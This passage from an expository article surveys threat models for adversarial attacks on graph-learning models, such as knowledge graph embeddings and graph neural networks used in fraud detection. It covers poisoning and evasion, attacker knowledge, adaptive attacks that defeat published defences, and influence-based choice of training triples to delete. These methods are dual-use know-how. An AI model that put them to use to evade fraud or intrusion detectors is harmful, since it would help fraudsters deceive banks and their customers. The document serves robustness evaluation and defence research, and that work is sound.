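# Threat models for adversarial attacks on graph learning: attacker access, edits near the target, and attacks on several targets

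## Graph-learning models and the parts of a threat model

Graph learning is machine learning that makes predictions from the links between things as well as from the things themselves. Its data is a graph, which is a set of nodes, such as people, scientific papers or bank accounts, joined by links, such as friendships, citations or payments. Internet companies use graph models to recommend products, detect fraud and predict which loans will default, so some people in the data stand to gain if the model makes a wrong prediction about them.

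An adversarial attack changes a small part of the graph to cause such an error. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of these attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. It notes that links let a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts change the prediction for an account the fraudster does not control, which is impossible when a model judges each account alone. How much damage an attack does depends heavily on what its designers let the attacker know and change. The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about both.

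The running example is a bank's fraud-detection graph, whose nodes are people and bank accounts. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its attacks on a graph of this kind, where the model correctly predicts that Sam is allied with Joe and an attacker wants it to predict the opposite. A knowledge graph embedding can predict whether Sam is allied with Joe. If the bank also wants to know whether Account 1 is fraudulent, it can use a graph neural network.

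### Knowledge graphs and link prediction

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The bank's graph might contain (Sam, holds, Account 1), (Account 1, pays, Account 2) and (Joe, holds, Account 2). Each triple is a directed, labelled link, and two entities can have several links between them. Real knowledge graphs have large gaps. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, report that over 70% of the people in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, have no recorded place of birth. Link prediction is the task of filling such gaps from the facts already in the graph, for example by finding the entity that completes (Sam, allied_with, ?).

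A knowledge graph embedding does this by learning a vector, a short list of numbers, for every entity and every relation. A scoring function then combines three vectors into one number, and a higher number means a more plausible fact. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, proposed a very simple scoring function, DistMult, which multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the products:

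score(s, r, o) = Σᵢ sᵢ × rᵢ × oᵢ

With two dimensions, let Sam be (1, 2), allied_with be (1, 0.5) and Joe be (2, 1). The score of (Sam, allied_with, Joe) is 1 × 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 3. Another customer, Ann, has the vector (−1, 1), so (Sam, allied_with, Ann) scores −1 + 1 = 0, and the model ranks Joe above Ann. Swapping subject and object leaves a DistMult score unchanged, because the order of multiplication does not matter. This is harmless for an alliance but wrong for "holds", since an account does not hold a person. ComplEx, a related model, avoids this problem by using complex numbers.

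In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues treated a relation as a movement through space instead. In their model, TransE, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land close to the object's vector, so the score is minus the remaining distance:

score(s, r, o) = −‖s + r − o‖

TransE learns its own vectors. Let Sam be (1, 2), allied_with (2, −1), Joe (3, 2) and Ann (0, 5). Sam plus the relation gives (3, 1), which is at distance 1 from Joe and 5 from Ann, so the scores are −1 and −5. The score depends on direction, and the reversed triple (Joe, allied_with, Sam) scores about −4.1. A relation that always holds in both directions therefore pushes its TransE vector towards zero, the opposite weakness to DistMult's. Bordes and colleagues chose the design mainly for hierarchies, where one step along the vector leads from parent to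 child.

Training either model involves replacing the subject or object of a true triple with a random entity, then adjusting the vectors until the true triple outscores the corrupted one by some margin. Sam's vector is therefore a compromise among all the triples in which Sam occurs. An attacker can change that compromise by deleting one of those triples or adding a false one, and the change takes effect the next time the model trains. If such an edit moved Joe's DistMult vector to (−1, 0.5) and left the other vectors unchanged, the true triple would score −0.5 and Ann would move ahead of Joe.

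Evaluators convert raw scores into ranks because the scores are hard to interpret on their own. For each test triple, the model scores every entity as a possible object, then every entity as a possible subject, and the evaluator records the correct answer's rank in each list. Bordes and colleagues introduced a now-standard correction called filtering. If the graph already records that Sam is allied with Mia, scoring Mia higher than the test answer is not a mistake, so the evaluator removes Mia from the list before computing the rank. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by each rank. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. Hits@1 is the share of predictions that rank the correct answer first, which is one in three here.

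MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the ranking. Joe's fall from first place to second lowers his reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from tenth to twentieth lowers it by only 0.05. Attack studies also usually choose targets that start near the top. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew theirs from the test triples that the victim model ranked first, so their results begin at an MRR of 1.00, although DistMult's MRR over one of their full test sets was 0.48. The rule for ties also needs checking. Rossi and colleagues point out that under the most lenient rule, a model that gives every entity the same score gets a perfect result, so an attack that completely wrecked a model could appear to have had no effect.

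Two benchmark graphs recur in this literature. WN18RR, which holds lexical relations between word senses from the WordNet dictionary, is sparse. The version that Bhardwaj and colleagues used has 86,835 training triples over 40,559 entities, so each entity appears in about 4 triples on average. FB15k-237, a set of general facts from Freebase, is dense, with 272,115 training triples over 14,505 entities, or about 38 per entity. Both are repaired versions of older sets in which many test triples were training triples in reverse. If the training data held (o, hypernym, s), for example, the test set might contain (s, hyponym, o). *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) showed that a simple rule using these reversals could match the best models on the older sets, and introduced WN18RR in response.

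### Node classification with a graph neural network

To label Account 1, the bank needs a model that assigns classes to nodes. In node classification, a few nodes have known labels, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate", and the model predicts the rest from the nodes' features and links. A graph neural network does this by message passing, which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out as a general scheme covering at least eight earlier models. Each node v starts with a vector h(v) of its own features. In every round, v sums the messages from its neighbours w and then updates its vector:

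m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(w), e(v, w)), summing over the neighbours w

new h(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

Here e(v, w) holds the features of the link, such as the size of a payment, and training determines the functions M and U. Each round is one layer of the network.

Most attack studies start from the graph convolutional network, or GCN. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave every node a link to itself and weighted the message from node w to node v by 1/√(d(v) × d(w)), where d is a node's number of links, including the one to itself. A neighbour with d = 4 carries weight 1/4 at a node that also has d = 4, but only 1/20 at a node with d = 100. One false link therefore affects a node with many links less than a node with few. This fits the observation of Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, that nodes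 with many links are typically harder to attack.

The number of layers limits how far information travels. *AGL* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which describes Ant Financial's graph-learning system, states as a theorem that a k-layer network's output for a node depends only on the nodes within k hops, the links among them, and their features. The proof is by induction. With no layers, a node's vector is its own features, and each further layer brings in the previous layer's vectors from immediate neighbours, which extends the reach by one hop. In the chain Account 1 – Sam – Account 2 – Joe – Account 3, a two-layer network that classifies Account 1 uses nothing beyond Account 2. If Joe closes Account 3 after training, the prediction for Account 1 does not change.

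An attacker can get around this limit. Adding a link from Account 1 to Joe puts Joe one hop away. In a GCN, adding a link between Account 2 and another node also changes Account 2's d, and therefore the weight of its message, even though the other node's features never reach Account 1. The limit also applies only to a trained model. All nodes share the functions learned in training, so an edit made anywhere in the graph before training can in principle change every prediction.

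The classification margin measures how close a prediction is to flipping. It is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. Suppose Account 1 is fraudulent, and the network gives it a probability of 0.8 for "fraudulent" and 0.2 for "legitimate". The margin is 0.6. If an attack moves the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, the margin becomes −0.1 and the model classifies the account as legitimate. An attack that only shrinks the margin to 0.1 counts as a failure when measured by misclassification rate, even though another small change could then flip the prediction.

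Cora, the usual small benchmark for this task, is a graph of 2,708 scientific papers in 7 subject classes, with 5,429 citation links. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class. A payments company might want to defend a far larger graph. Zhang and colleagues ran a two-layer network on one with 6.23 billion nodes and 338 billion links.

### Poisoning, evasion and the kinds of edit

An attacker can edit the graph before or after the model trains. In poisoning, the edits enter the training data, so the model learns from the altered graph. In evasion, the model has already trained on clean data, and the edits change only the input for the prediction. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between training-stage and deployment-stage attacks for machine learning in general.

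The distinction between evasion and poisoning is less clear for graphs than for images. In the usual node classification set-up, the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training, without their labels. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion, which assumes a fixed model, is unrealistic there because the operator would have to retrain on the manipulated graph. This holds when the operator classifies the graph only once. But if a bank retrains its model monthly and scores accounts daily, an attack between retrainings is evasion. Ngo and colleagues tested both settings on Cora with a budget of one edit per target. Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues designed, made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of target nodes under evasion and 33.5% under poisoning. All seven attacks in the comparison did better under poisoning, by 0.7 to 4.8 percentage points.

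Knowledge graph embeddings of the kind described above do not allow evasion in the same way. The model computes the score of (Sam, allied_with, Joe) from three stored vectors, and a triple added after training does not change them. Attacks on these models are therefore poisoning attacks, and evaluating them requires retraining the model.

Edits also differ in what they change. The simplest add or delete links among existing nodes. *AuditVotes* (2025), a method for proving that a node's prediction cannot change under bounded edits, sets separate limits of r_a added links and r_d deleted links. Separate limits are sensible because the two operations are rarely equally hard for an attacker. Sam can create a link by sending money to a stranger, but would need access to the bank's database to delete the record of an old payment.

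Node injection adds new nodes without changing the original ones. In the fraud graph, it corresponds to opening an account. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) represents the enlarged graph as a table of links in which the entries for links between original nodes stay the same. The attacker chooses the new nodes' features and their links to the old nodes, within separate budgets for nodes, links and features. Injection is often a more believable assumption than changing the existing graph. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, an intruder in a company's computer network can add nodes to the traffic graph by contacting outside devices or compromising internal machines, but cannot access the detector to change the graph's features.

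All these variants fit one formula. Let G be the original graph, P(G) the set of graphs that the permitted edits can reach within the budget, and T the set of targets. The attacker looks for the graph G′ that solves

maximise Σ loss(f(θ, G′), t) over all G′ in P(G), summing over the targets t in T

where f is the victim model and θ its parameters. Under evasion, θ comes from training on G and stays fixed. Under poisoning, θ comes from training on G′, so the problem contains a second optimisation: every candidate graph implies a new model. The loss can be any measure of error on the targets. Zügner and colleagues used the logarithmic form of the margin, the log-probability of the best wrong class minus that of the original class. For a triple, a natural choice is minus its score.

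Nobody solves exactly for the attacker's best edits on a graph of realistic size. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers where a link could be added or deleted, and nearly 7 trillion ways to choose two of those pairs. In FB15k-237, one entity can be the subject of about 3.4 million different triples. Under poisoning, an exact search would have to train a model for each option. Published attacks therefore estimate the effect of an edit, for example from gradients or from the similarity between triples, and try only the most promising ones. The damage an attack achieves is thus a lower bound on the damage the threat model allows, and a weak result may be due to either a robust model or a poor search.

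### The five parts of a threat model

The formula shows which assumptions an evaluator has to specify. The loss expresses the attacker's goal, P(G) combines the permitted edits with the budget, and T lists the targets. The attacker's knowledge does not appear in the formula, but it determines how well the attacker can search, since an attacker who cannot see θ has to work from a substitute.

The goal of Sam's fraud ring is to make the bank's model rank Joe low as an answer to (Sam, allied_with, ?). Its knowledge may be limited to the fact that the bank runs some graph model, or may include the trained vectors if an insider handed them over. The permitted edits are those a customer can cause by, for example, opening accounts, moving money or registering addresses. The budget is the number of edits the ring can pay for, or can make before someone notices. The target is one triple, (Sam, allied_with,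 Joe). If the ring has thirty alliances to hide, it has thirty targets and can plan its edits for each separately or for all of them jointly.

Three published threat models, sorted in the same way, have little in common:

| Part | Bhardwaj and colleagues | *AuditVotes* | *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower the rank of a true triple, by poisoning | Change a node's class, by evasion | Change a node's class, by evasion |
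| Knowledge | Architecture and learned embeddings | Whole graph, features and classifier | Only the answers to a limited number of queries |
| Permitted edits | Add or delete triples that share an entity with the target | Add or delete links among existing nodes | Inject a node with invented features and links |
| Budget | One edit per target | r_a additions and r_d deletions | One node, with limits on its links and features |
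| Targets | Up to 100 triples that the victim ranks first | One node | One node |

Papers group these assumptions differently. *AuditVotes* has three headings, knowledge, power and goal, and "power" covers both the kind of edit and the number of edits. Keeping the two apart helps, because a budget has no meaning until the unit is clear. A statement that a model "withstands one edit" could refer to deleting one triple, which is about a quarter of the average entity's triples in WN18RR but less than a thirtieth in FB15k-237, or to injecting one node, which may bring several new links.

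## Deciding whether to measure the worst case or a plausible attacker

An evaluator first has to decide how much knowledge and freedom to give the attacker. A worst-case evaluation assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model and faces few limits besides the number of edits. The alternative is to assume only what a plausible attacker, such as Sam's fraud ring, could learn and do. Both approaches measure accuracy under attack, but their results support different conclusions.

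### Why extra access cannot weaken the best attack

Suppose two fraud rings want to hide the same alliance. Both can move money between the same ten accounts, but one also has an insider who hands over the bank's trained model. That ring can do at least as much damage as the other, because it can always ignore the insider and copy the other ring's plan. The same reasoning applies to edits. If P₁(G), the set of graphs that one attacker can reach, lies inside another attacker's set P₂(G), then

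max loss over P₁(G) ≤ max loss over P₂(G)

because the most damaging graph in P₁(G) is also a candidate in P₂(G).

This inclusion argument is the main attraction of worst-case evaluation. A model that withstands the best attack by an all-knowing attacker also withstands any attacker who knows less and may change less, so the evaluator does not have to guess which attacker the model will face. But the argument only ranks two attackers if one has all the knowledge and abilities of the other. *AuditVotes* assumes an attacker who sees the whole graph and the classifier but cannot add nodes. An attacker who injects a node after a few queries knows far less but can make a change that the first attacker cannot, so robustness against either one implies nothing about robustness against the other.

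The argument also applies to the best possible attacks, which published attacks only approximate. A poor search under generous assumptions can do less damage than a good one under strict assumptions. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) found an example in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. They built attacks with full knowledge of each of eight models, then tried every attack on every model, under both evasion and poisoning. In 15 of the 16 cases, the attack built for a model was the most damaging. The exception was an ordinary GCN under poisoning, where edits designed for a different model did more harm than edits designed with full knowledge of the GCN.

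A larger budget can weaken an attack in the same way. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* reports a detector's detection rate as three kinds of structural edit grow more intense. For one kind, the rate often rises again beyond a certain point. An intruder with the larger budget would have stopped before the rise, so it comes from the attack's fixed procedure and is not evidence that larger budgets are less dangerous.

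A simple fix is to pool results across attacks. At each budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues keep the strongest result from all the attacks they tried, including those that used a smaller budget, so their accuracy curves can never rise as the budget grows. Pooling also works across levels of attacker knowledge, so someone evaluating a white-box attacker should also run the gray-box and black-box attacks and keep the most damaging result.

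### What attacks and certificates prove

Robustness here means the share of targets that the model still classifies correctly after the worst permitted edits. Suppose the bank's model correctly flags 100 fraudulent accounts, and an attack limited to two edits per account flips 30 of them. Robustness is then at most 70%, because those 30 are known to fail and a better search could flip more. If the attack flips none, the upper bound is 100%, which is true of any model.

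A certificate approaches the true value from below. If it proves for 45 of the accounts that no permitted pair of edits can flip them, robustness is at least 45%. The other 25 accounts remain undecided until someone finds a better attack or a tighter proof. (Adding up separate proofs can also undercount what a model withstands when all targets share one budget, which is the reason for collective certificates.)

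The inclusion argument determines which other attackers each result applies to. In this table, a stronger attacker has all the knowledge and permitted edits of the evaluated attacker, and more.

| Result for one attacker | Consequence for a stronger attacker | Consequence for a weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | A successful attack exists | None |
| An attack fails | None | None |
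| A certificate holds | None if more edits are allowed | The certificate still holds |

A successful white-box attack does not show that an outsider could break the model. A successful gray-box attack is more serious, because an insider could use it too. Certificates normally cover every permitted edit, however the attacker found it, so extra knowledge does not weaken them. They no longer apply if the attacker can make even one more edit than the certificate allows, or a different kind of edit.

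Evaluators most often forget the middle row of the table. Many attacks choose their edits with gradients, which estimate how much the loss would change if an input changed slightly. Some defences make these gradients useless without making the model any harder to fool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described this effect in defences for ordinary neural networks. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven.

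### The disagreement over realism

Mujkanovic and colleagues use white-box attacks to get the tightest upper bound they can on a model's robustness. They treat robustness as a property of the model, namely how well it generalises to inputs close to its data, regardless of who is attacking. They also argue that a model that survives such attacks is less likely to have a weakness left for a real adversary to find, which may spare its operator an arms race. In a footnote, they grant that weaker attacks matter too, since a real adversary is unlikely to know everything.

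Ngo and colleagues call white-box access "a strong but often unrealistic assumption" and give their attackers the training data and labels, but not the victim's parameters. Each attack uses the same surrogate whichever model it targets, because a real attacker may not know the classifier's architecture. Their benchmark also includes a version of one attack, PR-BCD, optimised directly against the defended model, and they report only marginal differences from the ordinary version. They exclude attacks designed to defeat a particular defence's core mechanism, so the small difference for PR-BCD may mean that knowing the defence helps little, or that this attack doesn't exploit that knowledge well.

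The broadest case for realism comes from outside graph learning. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked a security company for data from its commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 most targeted domains. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. The tricks were crude, such as blurring the logo (23 cases), cropping it (20) or leaving out the company's name (16).

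This is decent evidence that simple tricks are common, and weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot be certain how any page was made without asking its maker, and in their slides they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would exclude any page that fooled the detector completely.

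Apruzzese and colleagues recommend including costs in the threat model. An attack is likely when its benefit to the attacker is high relative to its cost, and a defence is worth building when it costs less than the damage it is likely to prevent. The costs should include people's time. In a contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries, but its two members took 42 days, while a contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are worth studying, despite the old security principle that a system should stay safe when its design is public. They still consider it appropriate for researchers to study the worst case, including attackers with perfect knowledge.

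Others have since taken the argument further. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks are not worthwhile in network intrusion detection, where outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that many threats do not warrant a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a safeguard outside the model works better. They also identify cases where robust models are necessary.

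One reply is that attackers find gradients convenient but don't need them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who tries random changes and keeps the best, and treats this as much the same strategy as its own gradient attack, but less efficient at choosing candidates. On graphs, the most effective attack on single nodes in the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues was usually a brute-force search without gradients. It tries every possible link change at the target and its neighbours, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats until the budget runs out. But on a graph of 2,485 papers, this search needs tens of thousands of evaluations for a target with four links and a budget of four changes. An attacker with a copy of the model can easily run that many, while one querying a live system would have to get past defences like Facebook's,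 whose first layer is meant to block automated requests.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with the reports of 271 practitioners. Their results offer some evidence for each side, since all six attacks apply to systems in use, but research often assumes that attackers have more access than they would in practice.

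### Seven defences against an attacker who knows them

Whether the attacker knows the defence matters more than one would expect from this debate. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. In the usual non-adaptive test, researchers design edits against an undefended GCN and then apply the edited graph to the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost all published defences had faced only non-adaptive tests. They sorted 49 defences into categories and, before running any experiments, picked seven from six of those categories, usually the most cited.

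They left out adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples. Under poisoning, this training has no clean graph to start from, so it may reinforce the attacker's edits. A full attack on it would also have to simulate many smaller attacks inside every training run.

They first work out how the defence operates and probe it with attacks that need little compute, including edits that worked on similar models. They then run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. If part of the defence blocks the gradient, they replace or remove that part during the search, then restore the full defence to measure the damage. They also choose a loss that does not waste edits on nodes the model already gets wrong, and they tune the attack's settings. To be fair to the defences, they tune those and the GCN as well.

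The table shows how this worked for attacks on the whole test set of Cora ML, a version of the Cora citation graph. On a plot of accuracy against budget, the score measures the area between the model's curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores links. A score of 0 means that ignoring the links would do as well, and 1 means perfect accuracy. In each pair, the first score follows edits designed for the GCN and the second follows edits designed for the defence.

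| Defence | How it works | Main change to the attack | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features | Consider only links that pass the filter | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the table of links with a simplified approximation | Favour links that survive the approximation | 0.28 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.02 |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | Attack several copies trained from different random starts | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
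| GRAND | Blanks out random features in training and rewards consistent predictions | Fix the randomness and start from edits that worked on ProGNN | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| GNNGuard | Gives links between dissimilar nodes less weight in every layer | Keep gradients for links that the filter removes | 0.39 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| RGCN | Gives uncertain features less weight | Little beyond a direct gradient attack | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
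| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average of the messages with a kind of median | Compute gradients for all possible links | 0.40 → 0.29 | 0.18 → 0.12 |

The GCN scored 0.21 under evasion and 0.12 under poisoning against edits designed for it. When every model faces an attack designed for it, three defences score below the GCN under evasion, ProGNN ties with it, and only Soft-Median-GDC clearly beats it. Under poisoning, no defence scores above 0.13. All seven defences beat the GCN on the first score in each pair, but that comparison favours them because only the GCN faced an attack designed for it.

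The adaptive versions lowered the score by an average of 40% across single-node and whole-graph attacks. This is a relative fall in area, not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. SVD-GCN also did worst on accuracy, dropping to 9% when the attacker could change 5% of the links after training. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer, the study's other citation graph, than on Cora ML.

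No single set of edits would have exposed all of these weaknesses. The attacks on SVD-GCN mostly added links to nodes that already had many. In attacks on single nodes, deletions made up 17% of the edits for Soft-Median-GDC and 14% for GNNGuard, compared with 2% for the GCN. A new defence can therefore withstand every attack designed for older defences and still fail against an attack designed for it.

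Whether a plausible attacker would know the defence depends on how hard it is to find out or guess. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to build a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days to build one on SVD-GCN. An attacker may get past Jaccard-GCN's filter without knowing about it. A fraudster who sends money only to customers with similar profiles, to avoid looking odd, is already choosing links that such a filter lets through. The phishers who blurred their logos were also guessing, and some of their guesses worked. Leaving out adaptive attacks is therefore a stronger assumption than leaving out white-box access, and a claim that a defence works should not rest on it.

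### Adaptive tests of newer defences

Some defences published in 2026 do come with adaptive tests, usually to supplement a gray-box test. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPromptShield*, protect a pre-trained graph model by adding learned adjustments, called prompts, to the features of vulnerable nodes. They test it under gray-box poisoning and under white-box adaptive attacks, which draw on earlier work that designed attacks for representatives of seven types of defence. Such attacks are adaptive for the defences they were designed for, but they are transferred attacks if applied unchanged to a new defence.

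*RGDM* (2026) generates artificial graph structure to make training more reliable. In its main test, the attack comes before this step. In an additional test, the attacker edits the finished graph at a rate of up to 25%, and the method still beats the defence it builds on. That attacker bypasses the generator, so the test does not show whether edits to the original graph could mislead the generator. The paper limits its claim to the tested attacks at this one budget and states that the gains do not certify the method against arbitrary white-box attacks.

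*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker the most access of the three. Its defence, ProGAP, deletes suspicious links before classification, and the attacker has complete access to the link detector, the prompts and the classifier. Under adaptive evasion on Cora ML, ProGAP keeps 73.9% accuracy, against 64.8% for an undefended GCN. But SVD-GCN keeps 65.8% in the same test, although Mujkanovic and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to below 24% by changing 2% of the links. On PubMed, a larger citation graph, the adaptive attack leaves the GCN at 82.4%, while a gray-box attack at a 25% rate lowers it to 70.5%. The budgets and data splits may differ between these tests, but the results suggest that the adaptive attack was far from the strongest available. The 73.9% figure is therefore a valid upper bound on ProGAP's worst-case accuracy in its own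 test, but probably a loose one.

An evaluator can check an adaptive attack by running it on SVD-GCN, which a published attack breaks almost completely. If the adaptive attack fails, it needs more work before anyone relies on its results for a new defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues released the edited graphs from their study as a first test. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case, but a defence that keeps it on all of them still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

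## Setting the attacker's access to the model

For a knowledge graph embedding, access to the model mostly means access to the learned vectors. An insider at the bank may have copied the vectors for Sam, Joe and every other customer, or the fraud ring may have only the facts used to train the bank's model. Published threat models call the first case white-box and the second black-box, and treat them as very different attackers, though the measured difference between them is often small.

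Bhardwaj and colleagues studied the white-box attacker in detail. They estimate an influence score φ(z, x), which measures how much the prediction of target z depends on training triple x. The attacker computes this score for each triple near the target, instead of retraining the model without that triple, and deletes the triple with the highest score.

### Three estimates of a triple's influence

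The estimate that needs the least computation compares the vectors of triples. The attacker gets a vector for each triple by stopping DistMult's calculation before the final addition. With the vectors used earlier for Sam, allied_with and Joe, the target's vector is (1 × 1 × 2, 2 × 0.5 × 1) = (2, 1). If two triples have similar vectors, training on one may have helped the model learn the other. To compute this measure, called instance similarity, the attacker needs the learned vectors and the scoring function but does not need to know how the model was trained.

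The result depends on how the attacker measures similarity. Suppose that Sam occurs in two other triples, with vectors (2, 0.8) and (6, −3).

| Measure of similarity to (2, 1) | (2, 0.8) | (6, −3) | Triple deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 4.8 | 9 | (6, −3) |
| Cosine of the angle | 0.997 | 0.6 | (2, 0.8) |
| Distance | 0.2 | 5.7 | (2, 0.8) |

The vector (6, −3) is three times as long as the target's, and its length outweighs the wrong sign of its second component. Cosine ignores length, so it picks the triple that points in almost the same direction as the target.

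Gradient similarity compares what the triples do to the model during training. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on triple x with respect to the learned numbers. A training step of size η on x moves the parameters by −η g(x), which changes the loss on the target z by about

−η ⟨g(z), g(x)⟩

where the brackets stand for the dot product. If the two gradients point the same way, training on x also improves the prediction of z, and deleting x should make it worse. Here too the attacker can use the dot product, the cosine or the distance. To compute a gradient, the attacker must know the loss function as well as the vectors.

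One training step says little about where the model will settle once x is gone, because all the other triples still pull on the parameters. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, approximate the new resting point:

φ(z, x) = ⟨g(z), H⁻¹ g(x)⟩

H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. In a model with two parameters, H might have 1 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means the loss curves ten times as sharply in the second parameter as in the first. If the target's gradient is (1, 1) and two candidate triples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2), their dot products with the target's gradient are 1 and 2, but their influence scores are 1 and 0.2. The rest of the graph constrains the second parameter tightly, so deleting the triple with gradient (0, 2) would barely change it.

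The Hessian has a row and a column for every learned number. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave each entity and relation in DistMult 200 numbers, or about 8.1 million in total for WN18RR, so the full Hessian would have some 66 trillion entries, far too many to invert. It may also have no inverse, because the loss of an embedding model is not convex. They therefore added a damping term to make it invertible and used a sampling method, LiSSA, to estimate the product H⁻¹ g(z) directly. One estimate serves all the candidates around a target, but it takes as much computation as a full pass through the training data. It also requires that data, so an attacker who had stolen only the model could not compute it.

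### What the extra access achieved

To test the estimates, Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted one triple for each of 100 top-ranked targets and trained a new model on the remaining triples. This table gives the results on WN18RR for DistMult and for ConvE, which passes the vectors through a convolutional network before scoring them. All targets start at an MRR of 1.00, and a lower value means a stronger attack. The times show how long it took to choose all the deletions against DistMult.

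| Influence estimate | Needed besides vectors and scoring function | Time in seconds | MRR, DistMult | MRR, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple vectors, dot product | Nothing | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Triple vectors, distance | Nothing | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Triple vectors, cosine | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Gradients, dot product | Loss function | 7 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gradients, distance | Loss function | 8 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
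| Gradients, cosine | Loss function | 9 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Influence functions | Loss function and training data | 4,752 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Against DistMult, choosing deletions by the dot product of triple vectors did no better than deleting a random triple near the target, which left an MRR of 0.87. The likely reason is that, without normalisation, the dot product favours long vectors over relevant ones, as the worked example shows and Bhardwaj and colleagues also suggest. Cosine similarity lowered the MRR to 0.25 and influence functions lowered it to 0.28. With 100 targets, I would not read much into a gap of 0.03, but influence functions took about 70,000 times as long without producing a stronger attack.

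For ConvE, by contrast, deletions chosen by the cosine of triple vectors left the score at 0.87, while those chosen with gradients lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.25. Bhardwaj and colleagues think ConvE's triple vectors are a poorer guide to influence because they come out of several layers of computation. Knowing the loss function would have helped an attacker a great deal here. It would not have helped on FB15k-237, where deletions chosen by the distance between triple vectors left ConvE at 0.53 and those chosen with estimates that use the loss left it between 0.55 and 0.58.

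More access did not reliably make an attack stronger, even among white-box methods. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran three earlier white-box attacks against DistMult on WN18RR. CRIAGE, which approximates the effect of an edit with a Taylor expansion, left an MRR of 0.73, and Direct, which shifts an entity's vector and measures the change in a triple's score, left 0.88. Gradient Rollback needs the most access of all because it records the parameter updates from every triple while the model trains. It left an MRR of 0.95, making it a weaker attack than deleting nearby triples at random. It adds up each triple's updates over the whole training run without regard to the target, so it tends to find triples that matter in general.

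TransE ranked only 15 of the WN18RR test triples first, so its results on that graph come from 15 targets, and a single target can shift the MRR by almost 0.07. The results also depend on how the victim model is trained. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained DistMult with a different loss, binary cross-entropy, the cosine attack lowered the MRR to 0.12 instead of 0.25.

### Attackers who have only the training data

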